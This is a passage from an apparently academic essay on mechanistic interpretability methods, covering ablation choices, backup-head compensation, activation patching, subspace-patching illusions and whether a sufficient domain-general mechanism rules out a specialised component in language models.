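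Mean, resample and optimal ablation can also miss a domain-specific component. Suppose the specialised route adds 2 on every belief question. If the reference set consists of belief questions, the mean, every resampled value and the optimal constant are all 2, so all three methods leave the score at 5. If only one in ten reference inputs concerns beliefs, and the route adds nothing on the others, the mean is 0.2 and mean ablation lowers the score to 3.2. To test for a component dedicated to a domain, researchers should therefore take the reference activations mostly from outside that domain.

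Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a unit's activations on the two statements, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Replacing the activation with $v$ then delivers a dose of

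$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the unit's value unchanged, $-1$ replaces it with the value from the opposite statement, and $0$ sets it to the midpoint between the two.

A neuron might have an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart, so its midpoint is 5. On the true statement, $\Delta$ is $-2$, so zeroing the neuron gives a dose of $2 \times 5/(-2) = -5$. On the false statement, $\Delta$ is 2 and the dose is $+5$. Zeroing moves the activation far to the "false" side in both cases, making the true statement look false and the false statement look even more false.

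Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose for an individual pair can be very large in magnitude. If the neuron's activations on a pair are 6.2 and 6.0, replacing the higher one with an overall mean of 5 gives a dose of $-11$. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the dose in ordinary ablation studies is determined by the data rather than by the experimenter.

Ablation can also miss a necessary component if the researcher ablates it at too few positions in the sequence. Jedryszek and Crook first zeroed each of ESM2-8M's twelve attention and MLP modules only at the position the model had to fill in. Only zeroing the last layer's attention module caused widespread failure, in 91% of sequences. When they zeroed modules at every position, the MLPs in the first, second and fourth layers usually proved necessary too, because they prepare information at the start-of-sequence token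 that the last layer reads.

### When other units compensate

In the two-route network, removing the specialised route always lowers the score. A third unit could prevent this drop by adding 2 only when the specialised route is not working. Removing the specialised route would then leave a score of $3 + 2 = 5$, and removing only the third unit would also leave 5. Neither ablation would change the score or accuracy, although the specialised route supplies 2 of the 5 points in the intact network.

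In 2022, Wang and colleagues found compensation of this kind in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small. They described the circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which they called name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. Eight backup heads do more of this work when the name movers are ablated.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and ablating all three name movers reduces this margin only to 2.29. The three heads together therefore score 0.11 by the necessity formula. The ablation also raises the backups' direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs to prevent them from compensating,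 the margin fell by a further 0.57, making the total loss about a third of the original margin instead of a tenth.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one whole attention layer of a language model on factual questions, a later layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and might have taught a network to work with missing parts. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token currently has the highest score. If an ablation reduces that token's score, these layers lower it less, which offsets part of the drop.

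Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the pair attributed it partly to a few neurons in late layers and partly to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. When an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

In more recent measurements, normalisation accounts for less of the compensation. Gong and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 experiment with the rescaling factors fixed at their normal values, and about 80% of the growth in the documented backups' effect remained. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in four larger models.

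Ahmad and colleagues also argue that compensating units always respond to the signal in question, and that an ablation changes the size of that signal rather than switching the units on. Suppose the third unit in the example adds $2 - s$, where $s$ is the specialised route's output. It then adds 0 in the intact network, where $s = 2$, and 2 after the ablation, where $s = 0$. A unit that switches on only when the specialised route outputs nothing would give the same two results. To tell them apart, a researcher has to weaken the route without removing it. At $s = 1$, the unit that follows $2 - s$ adds 1 and the score stays at 5, whereas the unit that switches on adds nothing and the score falls to 4.

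Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They set the signal in these neurons to different levels and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the verdict at each level. The contributions of 68 units rose or fell reliably with the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of these 68 units counterweights, because their contributions rose as the signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to three signal levels predicted the contributions at levels in between fairly well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

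This is good evidence of a gradual response within the normal range of activations, though another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. Beyond that range the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task in these four models, and they chose the later units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. On GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' results agree in one respect, since the backups' contribution grew with each name mover removed, from one to three.

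With either explanation, a small effect after an ablation doesn't show that the ablated unit was idle. A researcher can hold later units at their normal activations during the ablation, as Gong and colleagues did. In the example, this keeps the third unit at 0, and the score falls to 3. This is the right way to measure what the specialised route does in the intact network. Testing whether the network could manage without the route requires letting the other units respond.

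### Removing several units at once

The surest way to expose a backup is to remove it together with the unit that it backs up. Let $\delta_u$ be the loss in score from removing unit $u$, and $\delta_{uv}$ the loss from removing $u$ and $v$ together. Their interaction is

$$I_{uv} = \delta_{uv} - \delta_u - \delta_v$$

In the example, removing the specialised route and the third unit together lowers the score from 5 to 3, while removing either one alone leaves it unchanged. The interaction is the joint drop minus the two individual drops, $2 - 0 - 0 = 2$. In GPT-2, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

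Testing every pair of neurons takes a lot of compute. Armstrong and colleagues examined 939,008 neurons. If these all belonged to one model, they would form about $4.4 \times 10^{11}$ pairs, and testing them all at a thousand ablations per second would take 14 years. Testing only the pairs within Mistral-7B would take more than three years at the same rate.

Removing units in pairs may not be enough either. If two backups can each replace the specialised route, the researcher has to remove all three units to see any effect. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but there are about 9 quadrillion ways to choose eleven of them, which is the combined number of name movers and backups.

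Gong and colleagues avoid most of this cost by fixing one set in advance. They remove a known set $S$, such as the name movers, and then measure how much more each remaining unit matters than it did before:

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. A unit that always matters equally has zero growth, while a backup has a large positive growth. Each candidate needs two measurements, so covering every neuron in Mistral-7B for one choice of $S$ would take fewer than a million measurements. Using each neuron in turn as $S$ would again require testing every pair.

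In GPT-2, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gong and colleagues prove that some backups can't be found without removing something first. If a backup is completely dormant, its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it can all be identical to those of a unit that the network never uses.

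They also checked that the result depends on which heads they removed, not just on how much damage the removal did. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed one of these sets instead, the method ranked a backup above another head only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

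The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. Across twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the growth score agreed with a direct measurement of compensation in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads selected by the growth score to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads. It worked better than adding each model's next most relevant heads, a harder comparison, in five of the eight.

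To use this method, a researcher has to know which units to remove first, and one who has already traced a general mechanism for the task has an obvious candidate. In the two-route network with a threshold of 1.5, removing the specialised route alone changes no answers. Removing the general route first lowers the score to 2 and leaves the answers correct, but then removing the specialised route makes them wrong. The method would be harder to use in a real model if the specialised mechanism relied on part of the general one, because removing the general one would then disable both.

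### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that activation patching and ablation measure different quantities, and that neither quantity limits the other. But researchers often use the two methods to check the same claim, taking a unit to be sufficient if patching it changes the answer and necessary if ablating it does.

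The proof concerns a network in which the units' contributions simply add up. The score on input $x$ is

$$s(x) = c(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, $\beta_i$ is its weight in the decision and $c(x)$ comes from the rest of the network. The network gives one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Let $A$ be an input with a positive score and $B$ one with a negative score. On input $B$, the two interventions change the score by

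$$\text{patching } i \text{ from } A: \;\; \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\big), \qquad \text{ablating } i: \;\; -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$$

Patching measures how much the unit differs between the inputs. Ablation measures how much it contributes on one of them.

Khemais constructs a case where patching and ablation give conflicting results. The smallest version has two units, each with a weight of 1 and an activation of 1 on $A$ and $-0.5$ on $B$, and $c$ is zero. The score is 2 on $A$ and $-1$ on $B$. Patching either unit's activation on $A$ into $B$ gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which reverses the answer, but ablating either unit on $B$ gives $-0.5$, which doesn't. Each unit is therefore sufficient by the patching test but not necessary by the ablation test. Neither unit compensates for the other, so an important unit can seem dispensable even without compensation.

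The opposite conflict, where ablation has an effect but patching does not, is just as easy to construct and matters more when looking for a dedicated component. Suppose a unit contributes $-2$ on both inputs, while the rest of the network contributes 4 on $A$ and 1 on $B$. The scores are again 2 and $-1$. Patching the unit from $A$ into $B$ changes nothing because its contribution is the same on both, but ablating it raises the score on $B$ to 1 and reverses the answer. A unit that contributes equally to all false-belief stories would behave like this, so patching only between two such stories would not detect it.

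The theorem is exact for this simple network, but real networks are not additive. In a single-author preprint, Khemais also derives a formula for one of the interactions that the simple network ignores, which is that ablating an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. In small trained transformers, the simple theory predicted the effect of an ablation less well when this interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of $-0.83$ over 39 ablations. The formulas for patching and ablation are therefore unreliable where units strongly affect one another, although the two interventions still differ.

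Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that such interactions also distort patching. Researchers usually read a patching result as the effect that passes through one unit, but it also includes a term for how that unit's effect depends on the state of the others. In GPT-2's name circuit, patching missed some units whose importance depends on other units and made others look more important than they were. Replacing ablation with patching therefore doesn't solve the problem of backups.

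Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often claim more than ablation or patching can support. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. An associational question is whether some activations occur together with refusals. An interventional question is whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual question is what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. They hold that ablation and patching answer interventional questions, for the prompts and replacements tested, and that counterfactual claims require a model of how the parts of the network depend on one another.

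Networks are unusually well suited to counterfactual tests because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the outcome directly. But the outcome holds only for that change, while the claim "The model needs this unit to answer" covers every way of removing the unit, including replacements that nobody tried. In the example with the third unit, the score is still 5 after the specialised route is removed. The ablation alone does not show that the route had supplied 2 of those points, because working that out requires knowing how the third unit responds.

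### Directions that matter only after patching

Compensation and redundancy can hide a component that the network uses. Patching can also make it seem that a network uses a direction when it does not. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a researcher patches a direction instead of a whole unit. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching it from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

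$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

which replaces the part of the activation that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone.

Consider two neurons. The first has an activation of 2 on $A$ and $-2$ on $B$, but no later part of the network responds to it. The second neuron could change the answer, but its activation is 0 on both inputs. The network therefore uses neither of them to tell $A$ from $B$. Now patch the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from $A$ into $B$:

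| Patch from A into B | Activations on B afterwards | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| First neuron only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron only | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The direction halfway between them | (0, 2) | 2 |

The patch uses the difference in the first neuron to turn on the second. Later layers then receive a signal they never get in normal use, and the answer may change just as it would if the direction encoded the difference between $A$ and $B$.

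Ablation doesn't expose the mistake. Removing the direction from $(-2, 0)$ leaves $(-1, 1)$, and removing it from $(2, 0)$ leaves $(1, -1)$, so later layers receive 1 and $-1$, respectively, instead of 0. The direction can therefore pass tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in trained models. For GPT-2's name task, they used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer whose patching changed the model's answer. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They obtained a similar result for factual recall. An MLP's hidden layer is usually much wider than the residual stream, so it has many directions that don't affect the layer's output, and these supply the disconnected half of the illusion.

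Alternatively, the layer might really carry the information in two directions whose effects normally cancel, and the patch might upset that balance. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that one could find such a direction in almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a circuit. Ahmad and colleagues note that the interpretation is still disputed.

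This illusion could make a true claim of absence look false, because an optimiser searching for a direction whose removal damages only theory-of-mind answers might return one that the intact model never uses. Patching the whole layer is a simple check. In the table, patching both neurons had no effect, but patching one direction within them did. A contrast like this is a warning sign but isn't conclusive, since two working directions that cancel would give the same result.

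In another, successful case, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the positions of the names, and confirmed its role by examining how the circuit's known heads use it. They argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend comparing an edit with others of the same size, using replacement values that occur naturally, and measuring effects on unrelated tasks. They treat passing these checks as evidence about the edit, and ask for further evidence that the unmodified model computes its answers that way.

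## Whether a sufficient general mechanism rules out a specialised one

Some claims of absence rest on an explanation rather than an ablation. A researcher traces a domain-general mechanism, shows that it is enough to produce the behaviour, and concludes that the network has no dedicated component. For theory of mind, the argument might run:

1. Tagging items in a story and fetching them later is enough for the model to answer belief questions.
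2. Therefore, the model has no component dedicated to other minds.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that if one mechanism is enough for a behaviour, no other part of the network contributes to it. That premise is false in the two-route network. At a low threshold, the general route gets every answer right by itself, but the specialised route still supplies part of the score.

Calling a general mechanism "sufficient" can mean that a general learning procedure is enough for a network to acquire the behaviour, that another system without the specialised component can produce it, or that a shared part of the network being studied can produce it alone. This ambiguity makes it easy to miss the gap between showing that a general mechanism is sufficient and showing that the network lacks a specialised one.

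### A general learning procedure

Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, and the same procedure adjusts all their weights whatever the text is about. Nothing in that procedure is specific to arithmetic or to reasoning about minds. Inferring from this that the trained model has no component dedicated to either requires assuming that a general procedure builds only general components.

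*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on image recognition. Networks trained only to recognise objects did poorly on faces, and vice versa. Networks trained on both tasks developed separate systems for faces and objects, although Dobs and colleagues had not built in a bias towards either task.

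The separation was incomplete. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early steps of face recognition used general visual processing, and only the final stages used face-dedicated components. A researcher who examined only the early layers of such a network could correctly report that face recognition depends on a general mechanism, but would miss the dedicated components in the later layers.

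The degree of separation also depended on the task. In a talk about this work, Dobs reported that networks trained to recognise food or cars alongside general object categories separated the tasks less. The same kind of training therefore led to largely separate systems in one case and more shared ones in another, so researchers cannot predict the outcome just from knowing that the training was general.

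Han and colleagues found a similar separation in language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. The sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four domains the researchers had chosen in advance. Brains save energy by keeping most neurons quiet, which might encourage specialisation. That cannot explain the specialisation in these models because, as Han and colleagues point out, the training objective does not penalise a model for using many neurons.

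These results are strong evidence against the assumption that general training produces only general parts. Chemla and Nefdt also question whether the training is general. Any finite set of sentences is compatible with many languages, which differ in the sentences the learner has not seen. To go beyond its data, a learner must therefore prefer some generalisations to others. For example, when researchers trained several kinds of network on the same ambiguous data, transformers inferred a rule based on hierarchical structure, while convolutional networks inferred one based on linear order.

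Chemla and Nefdt add that people have selected today's architectures over many generations for their high scores on benchmarks, many of which test language. In their view, a language model is therefore the product of two optimisations, training and selection, and its success does not show that an arbitrary general learner could do the same.

Their example of two networks side by side also shows how a general mechanism can distract from specialised ones. The mechanism that sends each input to the appropriate half is domain-general, and both tasks fail without it. Someone tracing the computation would find it at work in every task and might think it explains them all, but it only selects which half performs the task. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes a similar theory from neuroscience, in which the brain first decides whether an image shows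 a face and only then starts detailed, face-specific processing. The rival theory is that general-purpose mechanisms process faces in the same way as other objects.

### Another system that lacks the component

A researcher might instead point to a different system that performs the same task without a specialised component. If the task really is the same, this shows that it does not require such a component, but the network under study could still have one.

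Research on navigation offers an example. Neuroscientists have identified cells in and around the hippocampus whose activity seems to represent an animal's surroundings. Place cells fire when the animal is in a particular location, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near the edge of an enclosure. Many researchers believe these cells are the basis of an internal map.

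In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for the same kinds of cell in networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. They simulated an agent moving at random around a square area in a virtual laboratory. The agent could stand at 289 locations and face 24 directions at each, which gives 6,936 views. Luo and colleagues passed these views through several networks, including the convolutional network VGG-16 and vision transformers. Some networks had learned to recognise objects, and others were untrained, with random weights.

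Many units in VGG-16 met the criteria that neuroscientists use for place, head-direction or border cells, and most units responded to a mixture of place, head direction and borders. Luo and colleagues then trained linear regressions to predict the agent's location, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall from a network's activations. With 30% of the locations as training data, the regressions did much better than chance on the other locations, whether or not the network had been trained.

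To find out whether the spatial units mattered, Luo and colleagues ranked them by how strongly they showed the relevant property, then retrained the regression without the highest-ranked units as inputs. Excluding even a large proportion made the predictions only slightly worse, and excluding the same number of units at random had a similar effect. They concluded that spatial cell types arise in any sufficiently complex system and have no privileged role in spatial cognition.

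The journal *eLife* published the preprint with three reviews. One reviewer suspected that the result depended on the virtual room, whose walls had distinctive features that could identify a location. That reviewer also noted that the cells found in rodents keep their spatial responses in the dark, where a network that relies on images would have no information. Another reviewer asked why the analysis left out grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern across the floor and are perhaps the best-known spatial cells.

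The third reviewer objected to the conclusion itself. Most of the spatially tuned units in the network also responded to heading, whereas many cells in the brain do not, and the example place cells were more weakly tuned than real ones. The reviewer found it unsurprising that location could be predicted from many weakly tuned units, and argued that predicting location is not the same as navigating. To show that the spatial units had no special role, Luo and colleagues would have had to make the network navigate and then lesion those units. The reviewer added that the evidence for spatial cells in the brain also includes experiments that manipulated the cells directly.

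Luo and colleagues replied that they meant the object-recognition networks as a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, so the networks did not have to reproduce every finding about the brain. They argued that before claiming a cell type has a special role in navigation, researchers should check whether the same evidence would appear in a system with no spatial purpose. They defended linear regression as standard practice in neuroscience, and said they planned to vary the room and blur the images.

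The result is useful as a null hypothesis because it shows that units which look like place cells are weak evidence for a spatial system. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) reported a parallel case in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*. They randomly shuffled the weights of the image network AlexNet, showed it faces and 15 other classes of image, and still found units selective for faces. Someone who finds neurons that respond to stories about beliefs should therefore also look for them in an untrained copy of the model.

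But weakening the case for a component is not evidence against it. The third reviewer made a similar point about null hypotheses. Researchers must show that the real observations are no better than the control, not just that a control exists, and Luo and colleagues had not made that comparison with data from brains.

The exclusion test was also not an ablation, because Luo and colleagues removed units only from the regression's inputs and not from the network itself. They then retrained the regression, so it could find the same information in the remaining units. The test shows that spatial information is spread widely through the network, but a later part of the network could still read it from only a few units.

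A comparison system also has to match the whole behaviour. The image networks contained enough information to locate the agent from a well-lit view, but a rat can also find its way in the dark. Similarly, a small language model might answer standard false-belief questions without a theory-of-mind component, but that would be little evidence that a larger model lacks one if the larger model also answers correctly when the popcorn bag is transparent.

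Sometimes a system without the specialised component performs poorly. Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained only on objects had no separate system for faces and were poor at recognising faces. Han and colleagues ran their analysis on GPT-2, an old and much weaker model, and found the division between language and the other domains but not the finer division between formal, physical and social reasoning. GPT-2 also scored no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. This fits the idea that the specialised neurons are needed for reasoning, but GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways, including size and training data.

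### A shared part of the same network

The most relevant evidence comes from the network the claim is about. Even there, a researcher has to show both that the shared part produces the behaviour on its own and that the rest of the network adds nothing when it is present.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, ran experiments relevant to the first requirement. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, the ability to produce correct words and grammar, from functional competence, the ability to use language for things like reasoning, recalling facts and keeping track of a situation. They chose five tasks of each type, including making a verb agree with its subject (formal) and recalling which object is in which box (functional). For each task and each of five models, they built circuits from the connections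 with the highest attribution scores and found the smallest one that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks, with activations from a corrupted prompt in every connection outside the circuit. For the circuit for task $B$ on task $A$, the score is

$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_A(\text{only } B\text{'s circuit}) - m_A(\text{corrupted})}{m_A(\text{intact}) - m_A(\text{corrupted})}$$

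where $m_A$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer on task $A$. Suppose the prompt is "The keys on the cabinet" and $m_A$ is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If $m_A$ is 0.8 in the intact model, −0.8 with the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", and −0.6 with only the circuit for the box task, then $F$ is $0.2/1.6 = 0.125$. The circuit has recovered an eighth of the difference, but the model still prefers "is" to "are".

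The real scores were mostly this size or smaller. The median was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional. When one was formal and the other functional, the median was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task the circuit came from.

Nevertheless, all the circuits shared a large part. Every circuit included every MLP block in the model, and most of the shared connections ran between MLP blocks, at all depths. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone", and excluding it shrank each circuit by at least half.

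This backbone seems to be a general mechanism that every task uses but that is not enough for any of them. If it were enough for verb agreement, the box circuit, which contains it, should also be able to make verbs agree, but in general one task's circuit performed another task poorly. This evidence is not conclusive, because some connections push against the right answer, and those in the box circuit might have interfered. The tasks may also rely on different neurons within the shared blocks, as in Li and Subramani's experiments.

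Hanna and colleagues also measured the overlap between pairs of circuits as the number of connections they shared, divided by the number of connections in either. The median was 0.11, about what two circuits of 100 connections each would score if they shared 20. Pairs of formal tasks scored only slightly higher, at 0.15. By this count there is no unified component for formal language. But when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed their own group. This division was clearer when the units were whole blocks and heads, or single neurons, instead of connections. Hanna and colleagues favour running the circuits over counting connections, because a count gives a crucial connection the same weight as a minor one.

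### Separating the mechanism from the wording

Tasks also differ in their vocabulary, which might explain why a circuit for one fails on another. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave five models arithmetic problems in numerals, such as "2 * 1 + 3", the same problems in words, and prompts to spell out an expression without calculating it. The circuits for calculating with numerals and with words were relatively similar, but those for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were much less so, even though the expressions were the same. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on how the expression was written.

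Kisako and colleagues also tested whether one general mechanism works out the structure of both sentences and arithmetic expressions, which is plausible because both have parts nested inside other parts. The arithmetic task was to identify which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. The language task was to identify the main word of the most deeply nested phrase, which is "students" in "many students study" and "study" in "students often study". The circuit for one task could not perform the other, so the experiment gave no evidence of a shared mechanism for structure.

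In the arithmetic experiments, the circuit for working out the order of operations did not fully transfer to calculating the answer, or the other way round. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models do not calculate step by step as people do, and may rely on memorised results or rules of thumb. A mechanism that would be enough in principle may therefore play little part in what the model does, so a researcher who infers the model's mechanism from the structure of the task can be wrong.

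The size of a circuit also affects what it can do. Kisako and colleagues first kept the top 2.5% of connections for every task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions could also calculate them reasonably well. When they used the smallest circuit that could perform each task, the spelling circuits were less able to perform other tasks, which they illustrate with Qwen3-8B. They think the fixed-size circuits probably included connections that spelling did not need.

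The whole network is the extreme case of a shared part that suffices for every task. A large general part may suffice for belief questions because it contains a dedicated component for them. Before using such a part as evidence that no dedicated component exists, a researcher should remove the units it doesn't need to answer belief questions and check that the remaining units also matter for tasks outside the domain.

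Kisako and colleagues used only one circuit-finding method, looked mainly at the first token of each answer, and tested only English prompts. They also caution that a few connections may be important for several tasks, so two circuits can overlap little and still not be independent.

### A shared core with specialised additions

Even if a shared part of a network can do a task alone, other parts may improve the result. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in six multilingual models in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They fine-tuned the models on English, Chinese and French, and used the gradients to estimate how important each weight was for each language. This gave a core set of weights important for all three languages, and three other sets, each important mainly for one. They then zeroed the top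 1% of weights in a set and examined what changed.

Cui and colleagues mainly measured how well a model's activations predicted the recorded brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Zeroing the core weights reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60% on average. Zeroing the weights for one language had a smaller effect, which was strongest for native speakers of that language. They describe the language-specific parts as "additions or adjustments on top of a shared computation".

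The core result is hard to interpret because the lesion was so destructive. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million in one of the Qwen models. Such a model can barely process language, so its poor match to the brain may reflect a general breakdown. Zeroing random weights did much less harm, which shows that the choice of weights mattered, but Cui and colleagues accept that this does not settle whether a general breakdown explains the poor match.

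The smaller lesions are more relevant here because they left the models largely working and still had effects that depended on the language. The weights were not strictly dedicated, since zeroing those for English also affected predictions for French speakers, and vice versa. Cui and colleagues suggest that this reflects the similarity of the two languages. They measured how well the models matched brain activity rather than accuracy on language tasks, so their figures cannot be compared with the thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But the study shows why researchers should keep looking after they find a dominant shared core, since stopping there would have led them to report a single general mechanism and miss the parts that mattered more for one language than for another.

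### The same heads, doing different things

Two tasks can also use the same units for different computations. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied this with prompts about three points, A, B and C. In each prompt, they stated whether there was an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. They kept these facts the same and changed only the question, asking either whether both arrows on the path from A through B to C were present or whether there was a direct arrow from A to C.

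Mohapatra and Bassett slightly shifted the output of one attention head and measured how much later parts of the model responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head but reduced its influence on the residual stream further on. In the four other models, the selected heads also influenced later parts differently under the two questions.

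A second experiment changed the model's internal state without changing the prompt. Some prompts asked Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B whether the first fact in a list was true, and others asked about the second. The researchers computed the average difference in early activations between the two instructions. They added it to the model's activations when the prompt asked about the first fact, and made the opposite change when it asked about the second. Across both directions, the two facts required different answers in 512 prompts, and both models switched to the other fact's answer on every one.

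The same heads now responded to different information. In Gemma, the second fact's share of the response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and by 97 in another. Restoring either head to its normal output undid less than 2% of the change in the answer, so neither head alone acted as the switch.

A set of units that serves two tasks may not be a domain-general mechanism, because it may perform a different computation in each. For example, a model might use the same attention heads for belief questions and arithmetic, but the heads might retrieve beliefs in one case and numbers in the other, and pass them on to different places. Removing the heads would harm both tasks, and a researcher could correctly conclude that they were not dedicated to either. Showing that the model performs the same computation in both would take more evidence.

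One test is whether the same description of a head's effect works for both tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett made two linear maps that predicted a later head's response from a change in an earlier one, one for the model's normal state and one for its altered state. Using the map for the current state instead of the average of the two reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma, but by only 5.0% in Qwen. So the head's effect depended heavily on the task in Gemma and much less in Qwen. Both tasks involved reading facts about arrows, and it is not yet known how much a head's role changes between domains as different as arithmetic and theory of mind.

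### How much weight parsimony deserves

A researcher who has found a sufficient general mechanism may accept all this and still see no reason to believe in a second one. If one mechanism explains the behaviour, a theory with two seems needlessly complicated. This argument has some force, and we can use simple probabilities to work out how much.

Suppose that before examining a model, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a general mechanism sufficient for belief questions and a 30% chance that it has a specialised one. Suppose also that the two are independent, that either is enough for the model to answer well, and that the model cannot answer well without at least one. If the model does answer well, the probability of a specialised component becomes

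$$P(\text{specialised} \mid \text{answers well}) = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.46$$

The network's good performance is evidence for each mechanism that could produce it. If the researcher then finds the general mechanism, that mechanism explains the performance, which no longer supports the specialised component. The component's probability falls from 46% back to 30%, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

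However, the probability does not fall below 30%. Finding the general mechanism removes one reason to believe the specialised component exists, but it is not evidence against the component. The probability would fall further only if a network with one mechanism were less likely to have the other.

Training could prevent a specialised component from forming when a general mechanism is sufficient. Gradient descent strengthens a component when doing so reduces the loss, the model's error on its training data. If a general mechanism already predicts the text as well as possible, a specialised component cannot reduce the loss further. The argument from parsimony is therefore strongest when the general mechanism works on all relevant cases and leaves almost no error, and when the network has little spare capacity.

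A general mechanism that always gives the right answer may still have a loss that training can lower. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the general mechanism gives that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. A specialised component that raised the probability to 0.99 would cut the loss to 0.010, a reduction of about 90%, without changing the model's top answer. Training can therefore favour a component that makes no difference to accuracy.

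Lack of space is not usually a strong reason to rule out a specialised component either, since one with 500 neurons would take up about 0.1% of the MLP neurons in Mistral-7B. The specialised component might also have developed first and remained after the general mechanism formed. The backup heads in GPT-2 show that trained networks can contain several units able to do the same work.

Parsimony is a reason to start with the general mechanism alone as the null hypothesis, much as Luo and colleagues proposed for spatial cells. If the network uses only the general mechanism, removing a candidate component should harm performance in the domain no more than removing the same number of comparable units chosen at random. If it does more harm, and only in that domain, the simpler theory no longer fits the evidence. Parsimony is then no reason to keep it, because parsimony only helps to choose between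 theories that explain the results equally well.

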